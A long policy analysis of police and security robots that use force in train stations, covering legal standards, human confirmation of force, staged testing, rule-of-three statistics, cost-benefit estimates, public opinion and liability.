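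A station robot could gain time in a similar way, with stricter control for actions that do more damage when they are wrong.

| Action | Who decides | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Film, call staff and police, move closer | Robot | Invade privacy or waste people's time |
| Turn on lights, a siren or a spoken warning | Robot, but staff can stop it | Frighten people |
| Block someone's path at walking pace | Robot, but the operator can stop it | Cut off an exit |
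| Release smoke | Operator must approve | Hide the exits |
| Use spray, electric shocks, projectiles or ramming | Operator must approve | Injure the wrong person |

Smoke is a difficult case because it prevented more harm than lights and a siren in the virtual-reality experiment and isn't designed to injure people. But it would hide the scene from the operator who has to decide on the next step. Letting the robot take the milder actions alone is useful mainly because the robot can then be in position, with its camera on the scene, when the operator is ready to decide.

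Knightscope already sells a version of this without an armed robot. In its *The Autonomous Security Force*, machines detect events and give voice warnings on their own, remote staff verify what the machines pass on, and human guards or police provide any physical response. The company says that 90% of conventional security alerts are noise and that its software resolves them before a person sees them. That would make operators less likely to approve alerts without checking them, but no operator can correct the software if it dismisses a real attack. A buyer should ask how many dismissed alerts people have later checked and what they found.

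An operator could also approve force in advance against one man for, say, the next ten seconds. The robot would then fire when it had a clear line to him, even if the link dropped, so a person would choose the target without having to time the shot. Because the man might surrender or the software might lose track of him in the crowd, the approval should lapse if he drops the knife or goes out of view, and the operator should be able to withdraw it whenever the link is working.

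## Law and moral limits on force by machine

An operator who must approve a robot's shot needs to know when the law allows it. Lawmakers and judges wrote the existing rules on force to govern people, mostly police officers, and some of those rules fit a robot much better than others do.

### Necessity and proportionality

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are the main international standard for police. Governments are supposed to respect them in their own laws, though they aren't a treaty. Under the necessity rule, officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only if other means fail or have no prospect of working. Under the proportionality rule, the force has to match the seriousness of the offence and the aim. The limits on guns are stricter, and officers may fire at people only when there is grave danger, chiefly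 an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and milder means aren't enough.

People who favour the robot can point to Principle 2 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which encourages governments to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" so that police rely less on means that kill or injure. But under Principle 3, such weapons should be carefully evaluated to limit the danger to uninvolved people, and their use should be carefully controlled. A robot with an electroshock weapon is therefore compatible with the principles in general, but putting an untested one on a crowded concourse would go against Principle 3.

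Necessity also depends on whether the weapon works in time. If a sedative dart takes six minutes to work and the attack lasts three, a city could hardly argue that the dart was necessary to stop the attack.

Several of the other principles assume that a person is using the force.

| Rule for officers | What it would mean for the station robot |
|---|---|
| Give a clear warning before firing a gun, unless that would be dangerous or pointless | The robot can shout a warning while it drives, which costs no time |
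| Get medical help to injured people as soon as possible | Trained staff have to be nearby, because the robot can't give first aid |
| Pass regular tests of fitness and proficiency | The city has to test both the operator and the software, and retest the software after updates |
| Face no punishment for refusing an unlawful order to use force | An autonomous robot can't refuse |

The last rule is the hardest to transfer to robots. An officer can refuse a chief's order to fire at peaceful protesters, but fifty autonomous robots would fire if an official changed their settings to allow it. If the robots need human confirmation, their operators can still refuse, which is a reason to require confirmation however accurate the software becomes.

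The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) applies the general principles to each type of weapon separately, with a particular focus on protests and other assemblies. The weapon-by-weapon approach suits a city buying a robot because pepper spray, for example, is equally dangerous to someone with asthma whether an officer or a robot sprays it.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty, allows police to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary. In the Moscow theatre case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas but ruled against Russia over the planning of the rescue. A court could likewise find that a robot's use of force was justified but that the city had violated the attacker's right to life by failing to arrange for someone to check his breathing.

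### The "reasonable officer" in American law

The American test comes from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. According to the opinion, republished by FindLaw, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction starting and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Graham got out, ran around it twice and briefly passed out on the kerb. Other officers, one of whom insisted that he was just drunk, handcuffed him and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot, a hurt shoulder and other injuries before the police learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

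An anomaly detector might have flagged Graham too, since running in circles around a car is certainly unusual.

The Supreme Court held that force is lawful if it is objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. The three main considerations, quoted in Police Magazine, are how severe the crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting arrest or fleeing. Courts must also allow for the split-second judgements that officers often make. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a training document from the US government's law enforcement academy, teaches that officers needn't have chosen the best option, only a reasonable one. *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?* (Chang, 2022) reports criticism that the test is vague, hard for courts to apply and too deferential to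 police.

*Graham* made an officer's motive irrelevant, and in that respect the test suits machines well. Before 1989, most lower courts also considered whether the officer had acted in good faith or "maliciously and sadistically". A robot has no malice, so that factor would always have favored its owner.

A court has to assess the scene from somebody's perspective. If an operator fires by remote control, the natural choice is the operator's perspective, based on what was on the screen. If an autonomous robot fires, no person decided to fire at that moment. A judge could imagine an officer standing where the robot stood, but the robot may have had a better view than any officer and been much worse at interpreting what it recorded.

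#### What the robot "knew"

A later case, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), makes this problem harder. In 2016, an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and shot him two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court of the United States unanimously rejected that approach and required courts to consider the whole encounter, including earlier events known to the officer, because these can make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent.

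A violence classifier that scores five-second clips has much the same defect as the approach the justices rejected. If a bystander took the knife from the attacker 20 seconds before the robot arrived, the robot's latest clip would show only a man with a knife, while an officer who had watched the struggle would know whom to stop. The station's fixed cameras might have recorded the struggle, but it's unclear whether a court would treat footage on a server as known to the robot.

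The justices didn't decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. That question matters even more for robots, because officials may have made the worst mistake months earlier, for example by buying software that nobody had tested in a crowd.

#### How much latitude a robot should get

*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, offers a useful way to decide which police rules to extend to machines. Rules that constrain officers, such as the limit on how long they may detain someone, should usually apply to robots too, because an unjustified detention is no less harmful when a machine carries it out. Other rules give officers latitude because their work is dangerous. For example, an officer who stops someone on reasonable suspicion may pat the person down for self-protection, which a robot doesn't need. Before extending a power, lawmakers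 should also consider whether they want robots doing that job at all.

A remote operator is in no danger either, but may have only seconds to save a passenger. Some allowance for urgency would still be fair, but not an allowance for fear.

Nobody can predict that an officer will mistake a phone for a gun on a particular night, but a city that deploys an autonomous robot may know from tests to expect 20 false alarms for each real attack. If the robot then shocks an innocent person, the city can't plausibly claim the allowance made for split-second errors, because officials accepted that error rate with plenty of time to think. A sensible court would examine the decision to deploy the robot as well as the shock itself.

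### Robots that belong to private companies

*Graham* applies to police and other government agents, not to a shopping centre's guards. In the United States, private guards generally have little more power to use force than any other person, although the details vary by state. They can defend themselves and others, and within limits they can remove trespassers or detain a suspected thief. The UN principles don't directly cover most private guards either, because they define law enforcement officials as people with police powers, especially the power to arrest or detain.

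As Zhu and colleagues explain, American self-defence law requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is happening or about to happen. A person can't use force against a more distant threat or after the danger has passed. About half of the attackers in the FBI's 2024 figures left the scene. If an attacker had dropped his weapon and was walking to the exit, the police could still use reasonable force to arrest him, but a private guard's right to do so would be much narrower. A company using the same robot as the police would therefore need stricter settings.

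Self-defence law also assumes that the defender is human. Zhu and colleagues list established situations that include a person defending himself, someone else or his property, but not a robot defending a person. A court would probably treat the robot as a tool of its owner or operator.

*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is a precedent for tools that use force when their owner is absent. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. The gun wounded a man who had broken in to take old bottles and jars. Because the couple could not lawfully have shot him for that in person, they could not lawfully use a device to do it. A robot's maker could fairly reply that a spring gun shoots anyone who opens the door, whereas a robot is supposed to distinguish a killer from a thief. The strength of that reply depends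 on how often the robot makes that distinction correctly.

### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have deliberately killed someone with a robot at least once. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot and killed five police officers, then took cover in a college building. After negotiations broke down, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the explosives.

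The argument for necessity was strong, because the gunman had already killed five people and officers who approached him would have been in great danger. Whether the threat was still imminent is more debatable, since police had cornered him and had been negotiating with him for some time. Like the Sacramento drone operation, this case is a poor guide to the station robot, because the officers knew who the gunman was and had time to plan.

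The same year, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a barricaded man. A robot can therefore also make deadly force unnecessary, although this operation was also planned.

San Francisco debated whether to authorise police to kill with robots before any specific case arose. A California law passed in 2021 requires police to get local approval for their policies on certain military-style equipment, including robots. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that would have let police use a robot to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. The board reversed its decision the following week after a public backlash. Police in nearby Oakland also sought permission for an armed robot that year, then dropped the plan.

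The public argument was about killing, so it's hard to know how either city would have voted on a robot with an electroshock weapon. But California's law at least required the police to ask first. According to Isaacs and colleagues, the New York Police Department acquired its Knightscope robot and its robot dog without authorisation or funding from the city council, using money from civil asset forfeiture, in which police keep property they link to crime. Control of the budget therefore may not give a council a vote on such purchases.

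### Laws on armed robots and drones

Isaacs and colleagues surveyed American law in 2023 and found very little on police robots that move on the ground. A bill in New York would have prohibited robots from using force, one in California would have required local approval for armed robots, and one in Rhode Island would have banned most police use of robots. All three were only proposals, so a city needs current advice on its own state's law before it buys a robot.

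Drones face more rules. Federal law has prohibited armed drones since 2018 unless the aviation regulator, the FAA, authorises them, and seven states had addressed the matter by 2023. But the federal ban covers "dangerous" weapons, those that can readily cause death or serious injury, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers pepper gel. The FAA also does not generally regulate flights inside buildings, which helps explain how a company can sell drones that spray or ram people in school corridors. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

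It can also be unclear what counts as a weapon. Isaacs and colleagues describe a drone accessory, sold as a "sound distraction system", that can fire five shots in a salvo at 165 decibels each, compared with about 140 for a handgun. Sound pressure rises tenfold with every 20 decibels, so each shot produces about 18 times the sound pressure of a gunshot. A ban on only projectiles and electric shocks would not cover this device.

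#### Rules that a city could adopt

Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots at all, and they rule out lethal autonomous weapons for police entirely. If a city arms its robots anyway, they recommend much stricter standards than those for officers:

- Operators must try hard to calm the situation, since they are in no danger themselves.
- The robot may use less-lethal force only where it would replace lethal force.
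- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it complies with the rules.
- Independent reviewers examine every use of force and publish the results.

The second rule would prevent most of the added force that less-lethal weapons can lead to. The third suits a siege like the one in Dallas better than a stabbing. If the supervisor began to look at the scene only after the operator had decided, the 12 seconds that the operator needed to understand it could become 24. If both watched from the first alarm, the supervisor would probably add only a few seconds.

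They also advise lawmakers to define each permitted robot narrowly. Such definitions soon go out of date, which is partly intentional, because police then have to ask lawmakers for permission to use a new model. A council could also require permission for major software updates, which can change how a robot selects its targets without changing its appearance.

Writing rules early could also reduce the risk of hasty deregulation. Isaacs and colleagues warn that the public reaction might lead to it if a ban ever stopped police from using a robot that could have saved many lives.

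#### The European Union and the United Nations

The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It doesn't specify when a robot may use force. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety rules for products such as factory robots but excludes weapons and machines specially designed for police, so it might not cover a robot built to strike people. A European city would have to rely mostly on national laws on policing and weapons to regulate such robots.

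The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty on weapons of war, so an agreement there might not bind city police. Other UN work does cover policing. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which oversees a treaty binding most countries, said that countries should not use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use respects the right to life. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a 2014 report mainly about police use of force, Heyns asked the UN's Human Rights Council to remain engaged with autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts the sedatives a robot could carry.

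### Limits that companies have set themselves

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review customers' planned uses where possible. Knightscope also refuses to arm its patrol robots. A city that wants an armed robot may therefore be unable to buy one from the companies with the most experience running robots in public.

However, a maker can break the pledge or sell the company to someone who will. The pledge also covers only general-purpose robots, not machines designed as weapons. Some makers did not sign it, including Ghost Robotics, which has demonstrated a robot dog fitted with a firearm.

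Axon's plan for Taser drones shows how little power a company's own ethics board has. The board had rejected a proposal for armed robots, citing the lack of effective oversight of American police and their legal protection from liability. In June 2022, soon after the school massacre in Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones anyway, as a response to mass shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

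The board stopped the drones only by quitting, and the halt may not be permanent. Isaacs and colleagues wrote a year later that Axon had made clear it was still considering the idea, and that it had since bought the company that sells the sound device. One of those colleagues, Barry Friedman, was among the nine board members who resigned, so he is not neutral about Axon, but he knows how the board worked.

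### Whether a machine may decide to use force

Unlike most objections to armed robots, the dignity argument would not weaken if the machines made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who wrote the 2014 UN report, argued that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone even if it picks the right target. A machine can't understand what it means to end a life, so nobody weighs the person's life before it is taken, and the person has no one to appeal to for mercy. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2025 about both policing and war, objecting that autonomous weapons reduce people to data.

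The argument is about killing, so it has less force against a robot that uses pepper spray. But electroshock weapons and projectiles also occasionally kill people, and even a shock that leaves no injury is painful and humiliating. The argument is especially strong when the software has misidentified someone. A man stabbing strangers has given others good reason to stop him, and he has little reason to complain about who or what does it. But a bystander who took the knife away from him could reasonably feel wronged if a robot shocked him before any human had looked at him.

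Defenders of autonomy reply that victims have dignity too. Governments have a duty to protect people's lives, and the UN principles allow police to use even guns to defend others. A woman whose attacker is raising a knife would probably not want the robot beside her to wait for a human decision out of respect for his dignity. Police officers can also give very little thought to the value of anyone's life, especially when they have less than a second to decide whether to shoot.

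The last point is weaker than it looks, because even a hurried officer can see fear or confusion in someone's face and hold back. If he doesn't, he can be asked afterwards why. Still, the reply about victims is serious, and anyone who thinks a machine must never make this decision has to accept that some people will die who could have been saved.

How many depends on how long a human decision takes. In the earlier example of a knife attack with a drone nearby, human confirmation added only a few seconds and spared most of the innocent people whom an autonomous robot would have hit. Those people also have a right to protection. For the station robot, then, keeping a human in charge mostly helps to protect the public.

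Some objections to letting a robot use force on its own depend on how reliable its software is, while the dignity argument holds that a machine should never make that decision about a person. The two conflict when an armed robot is already beside a gunman in a school corridor. Better software would strengthen the case for letting the robot act alone there, but someone who accepts the dignity argument would still oppose it.

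Anyone who objects to a machine using force without a human decision should also object to a system that gives an operator only two seconds to veto that force. An operator who has no time to understand the scene hasn't made a decision about the person in it, and neither has one who approves every proposal out of habit.

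## Testing the robot and weighing its harms against its benefits

Before any robot carries a weapon, a city should find out whether its operators approve force out of habit, whether the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles, and whether the robot arrives in time. The city can learn most of this through tests, at little risk to passengers, if it runs them in the right order.

### Five stages of testing

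The table gives one possible sequence, starting with the least risky stage. The limits in the last column are suggestions. A council could choose others, but it should write them down before the first test, because officials who have already spent the money will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

| Stage | What it can show | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | False alarms on the station's own footage | More than one per million visits at a setting that still catches most filmed attacks |
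| Staged attacks | Misses, wrong targets and the time from first blow to shot | Any wrong target in 300 scenes, or shots that mostly come too late |
| Shadow mode | What the robot and its operators would have done in a real crowd | Operators approve force in more than 5% of false alarms |
| Unarmed trial | How passengers and staff react to the robot | A serious collision, a blocked exit or slower help from staff |
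| Limited use | Whether weapon, operator and medical care work together | One wrongful use of force |

Testing the software on recorded video is cheap and can't hurt anyone. If the station has kept 30 days of footage, testers can run about 3 million visits through the software as fast as their computers allow. But ceiling cameras film a crowd from above, while a robot's own camera mostly films backs and rucksacks, so good results on this footage may not carry over to the robot.

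Staged attacks are the only practical way to measure how often the software misses an attack, because a station might go ten years without a real one. In a closed station, actors would stab each other with rubber knives, play-fight, take the knife from the attacker and burst in as plain-clothes police, while the robot fired harmless markers. People who didn't build the system should write the scenes and try to beat it. If the software caught 90 attacks out of 100, its true detection rate would probably be between 83% and 94%, provided the 100 scenes were really different. The rate in a real attack could be lower, because actors hold back.

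In *shadow mode* the system runs in the real station and records what it would have done, but it can't act. Operators approve or refuse each proposal as if the weapon were live. At one false alarm per million visits, a single station would produce only about 37 mistaken proposals a year. Even if operators refused all 37, their true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 8%, so testers would need to use several stations or mix in recorded scenes. Operators may also take less care when they know that nothing will fire.

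An unarmed trial tends to reveal more ordinary faults, which can matter just as much. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope robot in 2019 to report a fight, but the button wasn't connected to the police department. Knutsson reports that officers in Times Square had to accompany their robot, and that Dublin, Ohio, collected no performance measures beyond arrests, tickets and criminal cases. The city could easily have counted how often people used the help button and how quickly someone answered.

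This stage can also bring benefits. In Mountain View, California, residents reported a man brandishing a knife, and police sent up drones to film him. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) reports that the video showed no visible weapon and that officers resolved the situation without force. If an unarmed robot often helped police avoid using force, the case for arming it would be weaker.

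Limited use means deploying the robot at one station, with one weapon, until a set date, and having a person confirm each use of force. If serious attacks happen there once in ten years, a one-year trial has only about a 10% chance of including one. The trial can therefore show that the robot hurts innocent people but is unlikely to show that it saves anyone, so a year without incidents should not be counted as a success.

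The drills have to continue after the trial, because a robot left idle for years may not work in an emergency. Cooney and colleagues give the example of six disaster robots that Japan developed after a nuclear accident at Tokai. A decade later, nobody could use them at Fukushima because funding and maintenance had lapsed.

### The rule of three

If the software raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the *rule of three* lets us be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

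The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, where *p* is the failure rate, so any rate above about 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

At a station with 100,000 visits a day, showing that the software raises fewer than one false alarm per million visits takes 3 million visits without a false alarm, or 30 days. False alarms would be about as rare as attacks at one per 365 million visits, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 30 years. A hundred similar stations could do it together in about 110 days, but a software update during the test would, strictly speaking, mean starting again.

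The 30-day test is also hard to pass. Software with a true rate of one in 2 million, twice as good as required, would get through 30 days without a false alarm only 22% of the time. Testers could instead decide in advance to allow one false alarm in 47 days or two in 63, which gives about the same confidence and is less likely to reject good software by chance.

The harder problem is that the observations are not independent. Many of the 100,000 people who pass through the station on Tuesday also passed through on Monday, doing the same things. Thirty days without an error in June are weak evidence of how the robot would perform on New Year's Eve, during a football final or in a week when many children carry plastic swords. The test should run across seasons and include the station's most unusual days.

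*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against carelessly comparing or combining such worst-case limits. Suppose two robots are each tested in 100 scenes, and the first hits no wrong targets while the second hits one. If a buyer applies the rule of three to the first but divides failures by scenes for the second, the first appears to have a 3% failure rate and the second 1%, although the first has the better record. Multiplying several worst-case limits together, such as one for the software and one for the operator, also gives a result more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires.

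### Harms and benefits at the station

As an illustration, suppose the station has one serious attack in ten years and, at one false alarm per million visits, 365 false alarms. If an operator had to confirm each use of force and wrongly approved 5% of the false alarms, the robot would use force on about 18 innocent people. If the weapon seriously injured 2% of them, the expected number of serious injuries would be about 0.4.

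To estimate the benefit, suppose the robot stops half of attacks and saves five people each time it does. It then prevents an average of 2.5 deaths per attack.

| Case, over ten years | Innocent people hit | Expected serious harm to them | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weapon | 18 | 0.4 serious injuries | 2.5 |
| Fast weapon, ten times the false alarms | 183 | 3.7 serious injuries | 2.5 |
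| Sedative that leaves 40% needing a breathing tube | 18 | 7 people on a breathing tube | Far fewer than 2.5 |
| The same sedative, ten times the false alarms | 183 | 73 people on a breathing tube | Far fewer than 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the fast weapon does much more good than harm. Even with ten times as many false alarms, many people would accept 3.7 serious injuries to avert 2.5 deaths, though the other 179 or so people would still have a grievance. The sedative fails in both cases because it would work too slowly to avert many deaths, even if fewer people needed a breathing tube.

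#### The assumptions that matter most

The frequency of attacks matters most, and the rate used in the example strongly favors the robot. If each of a city's 100 stations had an attack every ten years in which a robot could save five people, the city would have ten massacres a year. By comparison, the FBI counted 24 active-shooter attacks in the entire United States in 2024.

Suppose instead that such an attack comes once in 1,000 years at a given station. The robot then averts 0.025 deaths per decade but still hits 18 innocent people, because false alarms don't become rarer when attacks do. For each life it saves, it hits 730 innocent people and seriously injures about 15 of them. If attacks came roughly once every 70 years, the expected number of serious injuries would equal the expected number of deaths averted.

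The 5% figure is also optimistic. At the 18% estimated for members of the public in the aircraft experiment, the robot would hit about 66 innocent people in ten years instead of 18. It is also unlikely to succeed half the time, since electroshock weapons worked in only 51% of activations in Los Angeles. If the software also missed one attack in ten and the operator refused force in one in ten of the rest, the success rate would be about 41%, even if the robot always arrived in time and chose the right man.

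Running the software only after a person has raised the alarm would greatly reduce the number of innocent people hit. The earlier estimate of 20 false alarms in ten years would then apply, and if 5% of those led to the robot hitting an innocent person, it would hit one instead of 18. If the later start also halved the number of lives saved, then with one attack in 1,000 years the robot would hit 80 innocent people for each life saved, compared with 730. That is still a lot, and operators who know that somebody has pressed a button may approve the use of force more readily, but no plausible improvement in the weapon would help as much.

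These rates also conflict with the suggested limit for the last stage of testing, which would end the trial after one wrongful use of force. A robot that hits 18 innocent people in ten years has about an 84% chance of hitting at least one in its first year. A council that adopts this limit should therefore require a much lower false-alarm rate before the trial starts.

#### What the calculation leaves out

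Some of the omitted factors favour the robot. It might prevent severe wounds as well as deaths, and its cameras could guide medics to the injured.

Other considerations count against the robot. In a real attack, it may hit a bystander who has taken the knife from the attacker. Cooney and colleagues worry that people might be slower to flee if they think a robot will help them. The total also doesn't show whether most of the 18 people come from one group.

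The largest omission may be the temptation to use the robot for other things. If staff used it once a week on people who refused to leave the station, they would add about 520 uses of force in ten years, almost 30 times the number caused by false alarms.

### What else the money could buy

Dublin had planned to pay $238,440 for two unarmed robots over two years, or about $60,000 per robot per year. At that price, four would cost a station roughly $240,000 a year. Weapons, operators and tests would add to this. If they brought the total to $300,000 a year, the station would spend $1.2 million per life saved with a massacre every decade, and $120 million with one every 1,000 years.

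At an assumed $40 an hour, the same money would pay for one human guard for about 20 hours a day. The guard might be at the far end of the concourse when the attack started, and might not dare to approach a man with a knife. But on every other day of the decade, the guard could break up fights, find lost children and start resuscitation when someone's heart stopped. In a station with 100,000 visits a day, resuscitation alone could plausibly save more lives than the robot would.

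The robot can't fully replace trained staff, because somebody has to check the breathing of anyone it hits. A station that already has trained staff less than a minute away would pay only for the robot, while an unstaffed station would have to pay for both.

Barriers hurt nobody by mistake and need no operator, but each kind stops only one kind of attack. Bollards stop cars, and platform doors prevent people from pushing others onto the tracks. Neither stops a ticketed passenger with a knife, and badly placed barriers can trap people trying to escape him.

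One alternative is to buy the detection software without the weapon. Based on the average delays in the school attacks of 2024, software that raised the alarm after 5 seconds would allow officers to arrive after 113 seconds instead of 198. If the harm were spread evenly over a 198-second attack and the officers stopped it on arrival, the earlier arrival would prevent 43% of the harm. A fast drone with a weapon that worked at once could end the attack after 20 seconds and prevent 90% of the harm, but if it succeeded only half the time, it would prevent 45% on average.

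The two options are therefore almost equal when police are very close. When police are five minutes away, the quicker alarm prevents nothing in an attack of that length, and the drone is clearly better. Attackers tend to do more harm early on, which also favours the drone. False alarms would still send armed officers to innocent people, as happened to Taki Allen, so the city would need somebody to check each alert first.

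### What the public accepts

The most relevant survey, by Cooney and colleagues, analysed answers from 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. Participants watched eight-second animations in which a defender stopped an attacker, then rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable they found the defender's actions. Ratings were generally highest when a humanoid robot pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force. Americans accepted a robot's lethal force more readily than Japanese participants did. The only average rating below neutral was the one Japanese participants gave to a driverless car as the defender.

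That is encouraging for the station robot, but the animations showed an easy case in which everyone could see who the attacker was, the robot never made a mistake, and it used no electric shocks, sprays or drugs.

In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a real guard robot at a checkpoint. The robot refused a man entry, and when he looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again, it turned a dazzling strobe light on him. The researchers deliberately left it unclear who was at fault. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted such a robot in various places. Ratings averaged 3.46 for military installations and 3.06 for government buildings, but 2.57 for college campuses, 2.40 for hospitals and 2.36 for crowd control at public events.

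The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. People seem willing to accept a robot that stops an obvious attacker, but much less willing to be around one that might attack them. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, a similar experiment with 320 people, found that the robot's reliability affected how much participants trusted it. An honest survey would therefore give the expected number of innocent people hit as well as the number of lives saved.

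Studies disagree about whether women or men view security robots more favorably. In the checkpoint study, women trusted the robot more than men did (3.89 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), though everyone in the video was a man. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which women were less receptive than men to patrolling police robots.

#### Polls about war and surveillance

Large polls have mostly covered war or lethal force. In ITIF (2026), a memo from an American technology think tank, 79% of respondents said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 American adults, found that 57% would never let AI weapons decide by themselves to kill in war, while 29% would in some cases. These results suggest that voters would prefer human confirmation to autonomy, although they might worry less about a shock that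 rarely kills.

Public support also depends on how the weapon is described. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports an American experiment from 2015 in which support for autonomous weapons was 61% when the question presented them as effective protection for soldiers, and 41% when it presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* cautions that experiments often use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. A city would probably inflate approval in the same way if it asked residents about a robot that "stops attackers".

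Support for police surveillance is weak evidence of support for force. In Police1's *72% of San Francisco voters support police use of drones, live cameras*, the 72% figure was for use in active investigations, and an advocacy group ran the poll. The ACLU of San Diego, which wants to ban robots from even pushing people, sees San Francisco's 2022 protests against robots that could kill as a sign that the public agrees with it. But protesters aren't a random sample, and participants in the animation study mostly accepted a push.

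Licence-plate readers (ALPRs) are a close comparison because the police already use them and the public is divided. *Public support for ALPRs hinges on purpose and safeguards* (Burch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,435 American adults in which 54% opposed the readers in their community. Yet 84% accepted them for investigating violent crime, compared with 22% for general monitoring to prevent crime and 18% for watching protests. Short arguments for or against the readers barely changed what people wanted their own police to do, but 57.5% said their support would rise if the police adopted the safeguards they had chosen. A binding rule that limits a robot to attacks in progress would probably win more support than an advertising campaign.

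### Who should consent

Researchers usually justify a risky experiment by getting consent from the people at risk, but they can't collect signatures from 100,000 station passengers a day. Signs at the entrance don't solve this, because a commuter who objects to the robot may have no other way to get to work. Someone therefore has to decide on the passengers' behalf whether to allow the test.

An elected council is the obvious body to make this decision, and state law often leaves it open. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reports that a Massachusetts bill to ban weaponised robots failed, although Boston Dynamics supported it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, saying police sometimes need remotely operated robots for less-lethal force. The Policing Project, a group at New York University, calls for a moratorium on all robot force, partly because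 American police lack effective oversight. A council that agrees could still run the first four stages of testing, since none of them involves using force on the public.

A majority vote isn't enough if a minority suffers most of the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues note that communities policed with robots had no part in developing them, and that police didn't always answer requests for information. In *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, Marcu, Lin and colleagues also see a problem in deploying security robots without community input. After the staged attacks and shadow mode, a council could publish the error rates for each group, then hold hearings in the neighbourhoods whose residents the software most often misjudges. Hamilton and Shackelford mention participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how the police spend money. That would let people choose between the robot and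 a guard, rather than only vote for or against the robot.

People should consent to the robot before it is deployed. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), which covers the same survey as Burch, reports that nearly 60% of respondents wanted to keep existing licence-plate-reader programmes, even though most opposed the technology. People might likewise want to keep an armed robot once it was in use at the ticket barriers. The council could guard against this by making its permission expire after a year, so that keeping the robot would require a new vote.

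## Who answers when the robot harms the wrong person

A man is stabbing a woman on a station concourse when a passenger grabs him from behind and pulls him off her. The city's police robot arrives at that moment. Its software labels the passenger as the attacker, an operator in a control room approves the use of force, and the robot fires its electroshock weapon. The passenger falls, hits his head on the stone floor and suffers permanent brain damage.

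Five parties contributed to this invented accident. The operator approved the shot. A police commander wrote the rules and decided how many operators to put on duty. The city bought the robot, a manufacturer built it, and another company supplied the AI model that picked the target. The table shows roughly what the rescuer, or a prosecutor, would have to prove against each.

| Party | Criminal law | US civil rights law | Negligence | Product liability |
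|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent, recklessness or gross carelessness | The force was unreasonable and clearly unlawful | A careless approval | Doesn't apply |
| Commander | The same, in giving orders | Personal involvement or deliberate indifference | Bad rules, training or staffing | Doesn't apply |
| City or site owner | Rarely charged | City: its policy caused a violation. Private owner: usually doesn't apply | A careless purchase, test or deployment | Usually only if it modified the robot |
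| Maker | Rarely charged | Usually doesn't apply | Careless design or testing | A defect caused the injury |
| Model supplier | Rarely charged | Usually doesn't apply | Careless design or testing | A defect in the model caused the injury |

### Criminal charges and negligence claims

Prosecutors would probably not charge anyone. The operator believed he was stopping a stabbing, and a reasonable mistake like that is usually a defence. The main US federal crime for abuse by officials requires that the official wilfully violated someone's rights. Charges would be more likely if the operator had approved the shot without looking, or if the maker had hidden tests in which the software often picked the wrong person. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes criminal intent as a similar hurdle under Maltese law when an AI system causes the harm.

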